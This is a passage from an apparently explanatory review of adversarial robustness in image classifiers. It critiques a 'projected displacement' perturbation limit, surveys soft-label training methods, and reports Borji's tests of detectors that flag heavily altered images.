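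A variant counts only the pixels that belong to the main object, as outlined by a segmentation program. In one example, it lowered the score of a background edit from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score of an object edit from 0.68 to 1.78. The variant handles backgrounds better, but its limit is inaccurate when the program outlines the object incorrectly.

Small class-changing edits are a more serious problem. An edit's score is at most its ℓ2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class. The edit that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple had an ℓ2 size of 19, so it could exceed the limit only if a stored image of another class lay within 38 of the original. At the typical distance between ImageNet photographs, about 130, the edit would score at most 0.29. It would therefore probably fall within the limit, and a classifier would have to keep the label "goldfinch"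 to be counted as correct.

The paper's experiments could not reveal this weakness, because their class-changing edits replace one whole photograph with another.

The paper also reports retesting ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench with attacks of up to 16/255 that were scaled down to meet the new limit as well. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best classifier and from 4% to 17% for the weakest. The paper takes the increase as a sign that the limit excludes class-changing edits. But as the formula is written, the limit on projected displacement was also 16/255, or about 0.06, instead of 1, so no edit could move more than about 3% of the way towards a stored image. Classifiers would be expected to do better against such small edits even if the larger ones had not changed the class.

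No training method exists yet, and the paper invites others to develop one. The measure would be convenient for training because halving an edit halves its score, so a program can easily scale an edit down to fit within the limit. But training with it would only teach a classifier which edits to ignore, and would not provide labels for edits outside the limit.

### Work since these methods

Little work from 2025 and 2026 appears to build directly on the three training methods or on projected displacement. The closest papers change how a network learns from altered images, but usually for other reasons.

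*Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, describes several methods that replace the single original label with a "soft" label spread over several classes. Some take the soft label from a second network, whose invariance errors can carry over to the network being trained. Another bases the soft label on the altered image's distance from the original, although distance doesn't reliably indicate whether the class has changed.

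*Robust Alignment* (2026) argues that a network's internal representation of an image should be free to change as the image approaches a class boundary, as long as the predicted label stays the same. But if an edit within the perturbation limit changes the true class, keeping the label is still an invariance error.

Another option is to detect suspicious images and refuse to classify them. Borji tested this on pictures altered so heavily that people could no longer recognise them. Adversarial training did not help, as an adversarially trained network with 45% accuracy under ordinary attack kept its original prediction on all of these pictures. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of them. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal images flagged all of them, but it flagged none after Borji adapted the attack to evade it.

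Even a reliable detector of this kind flags only pictures unlike the training data, so it could miss a clear picture of a new class, as the autoencoder validators could.
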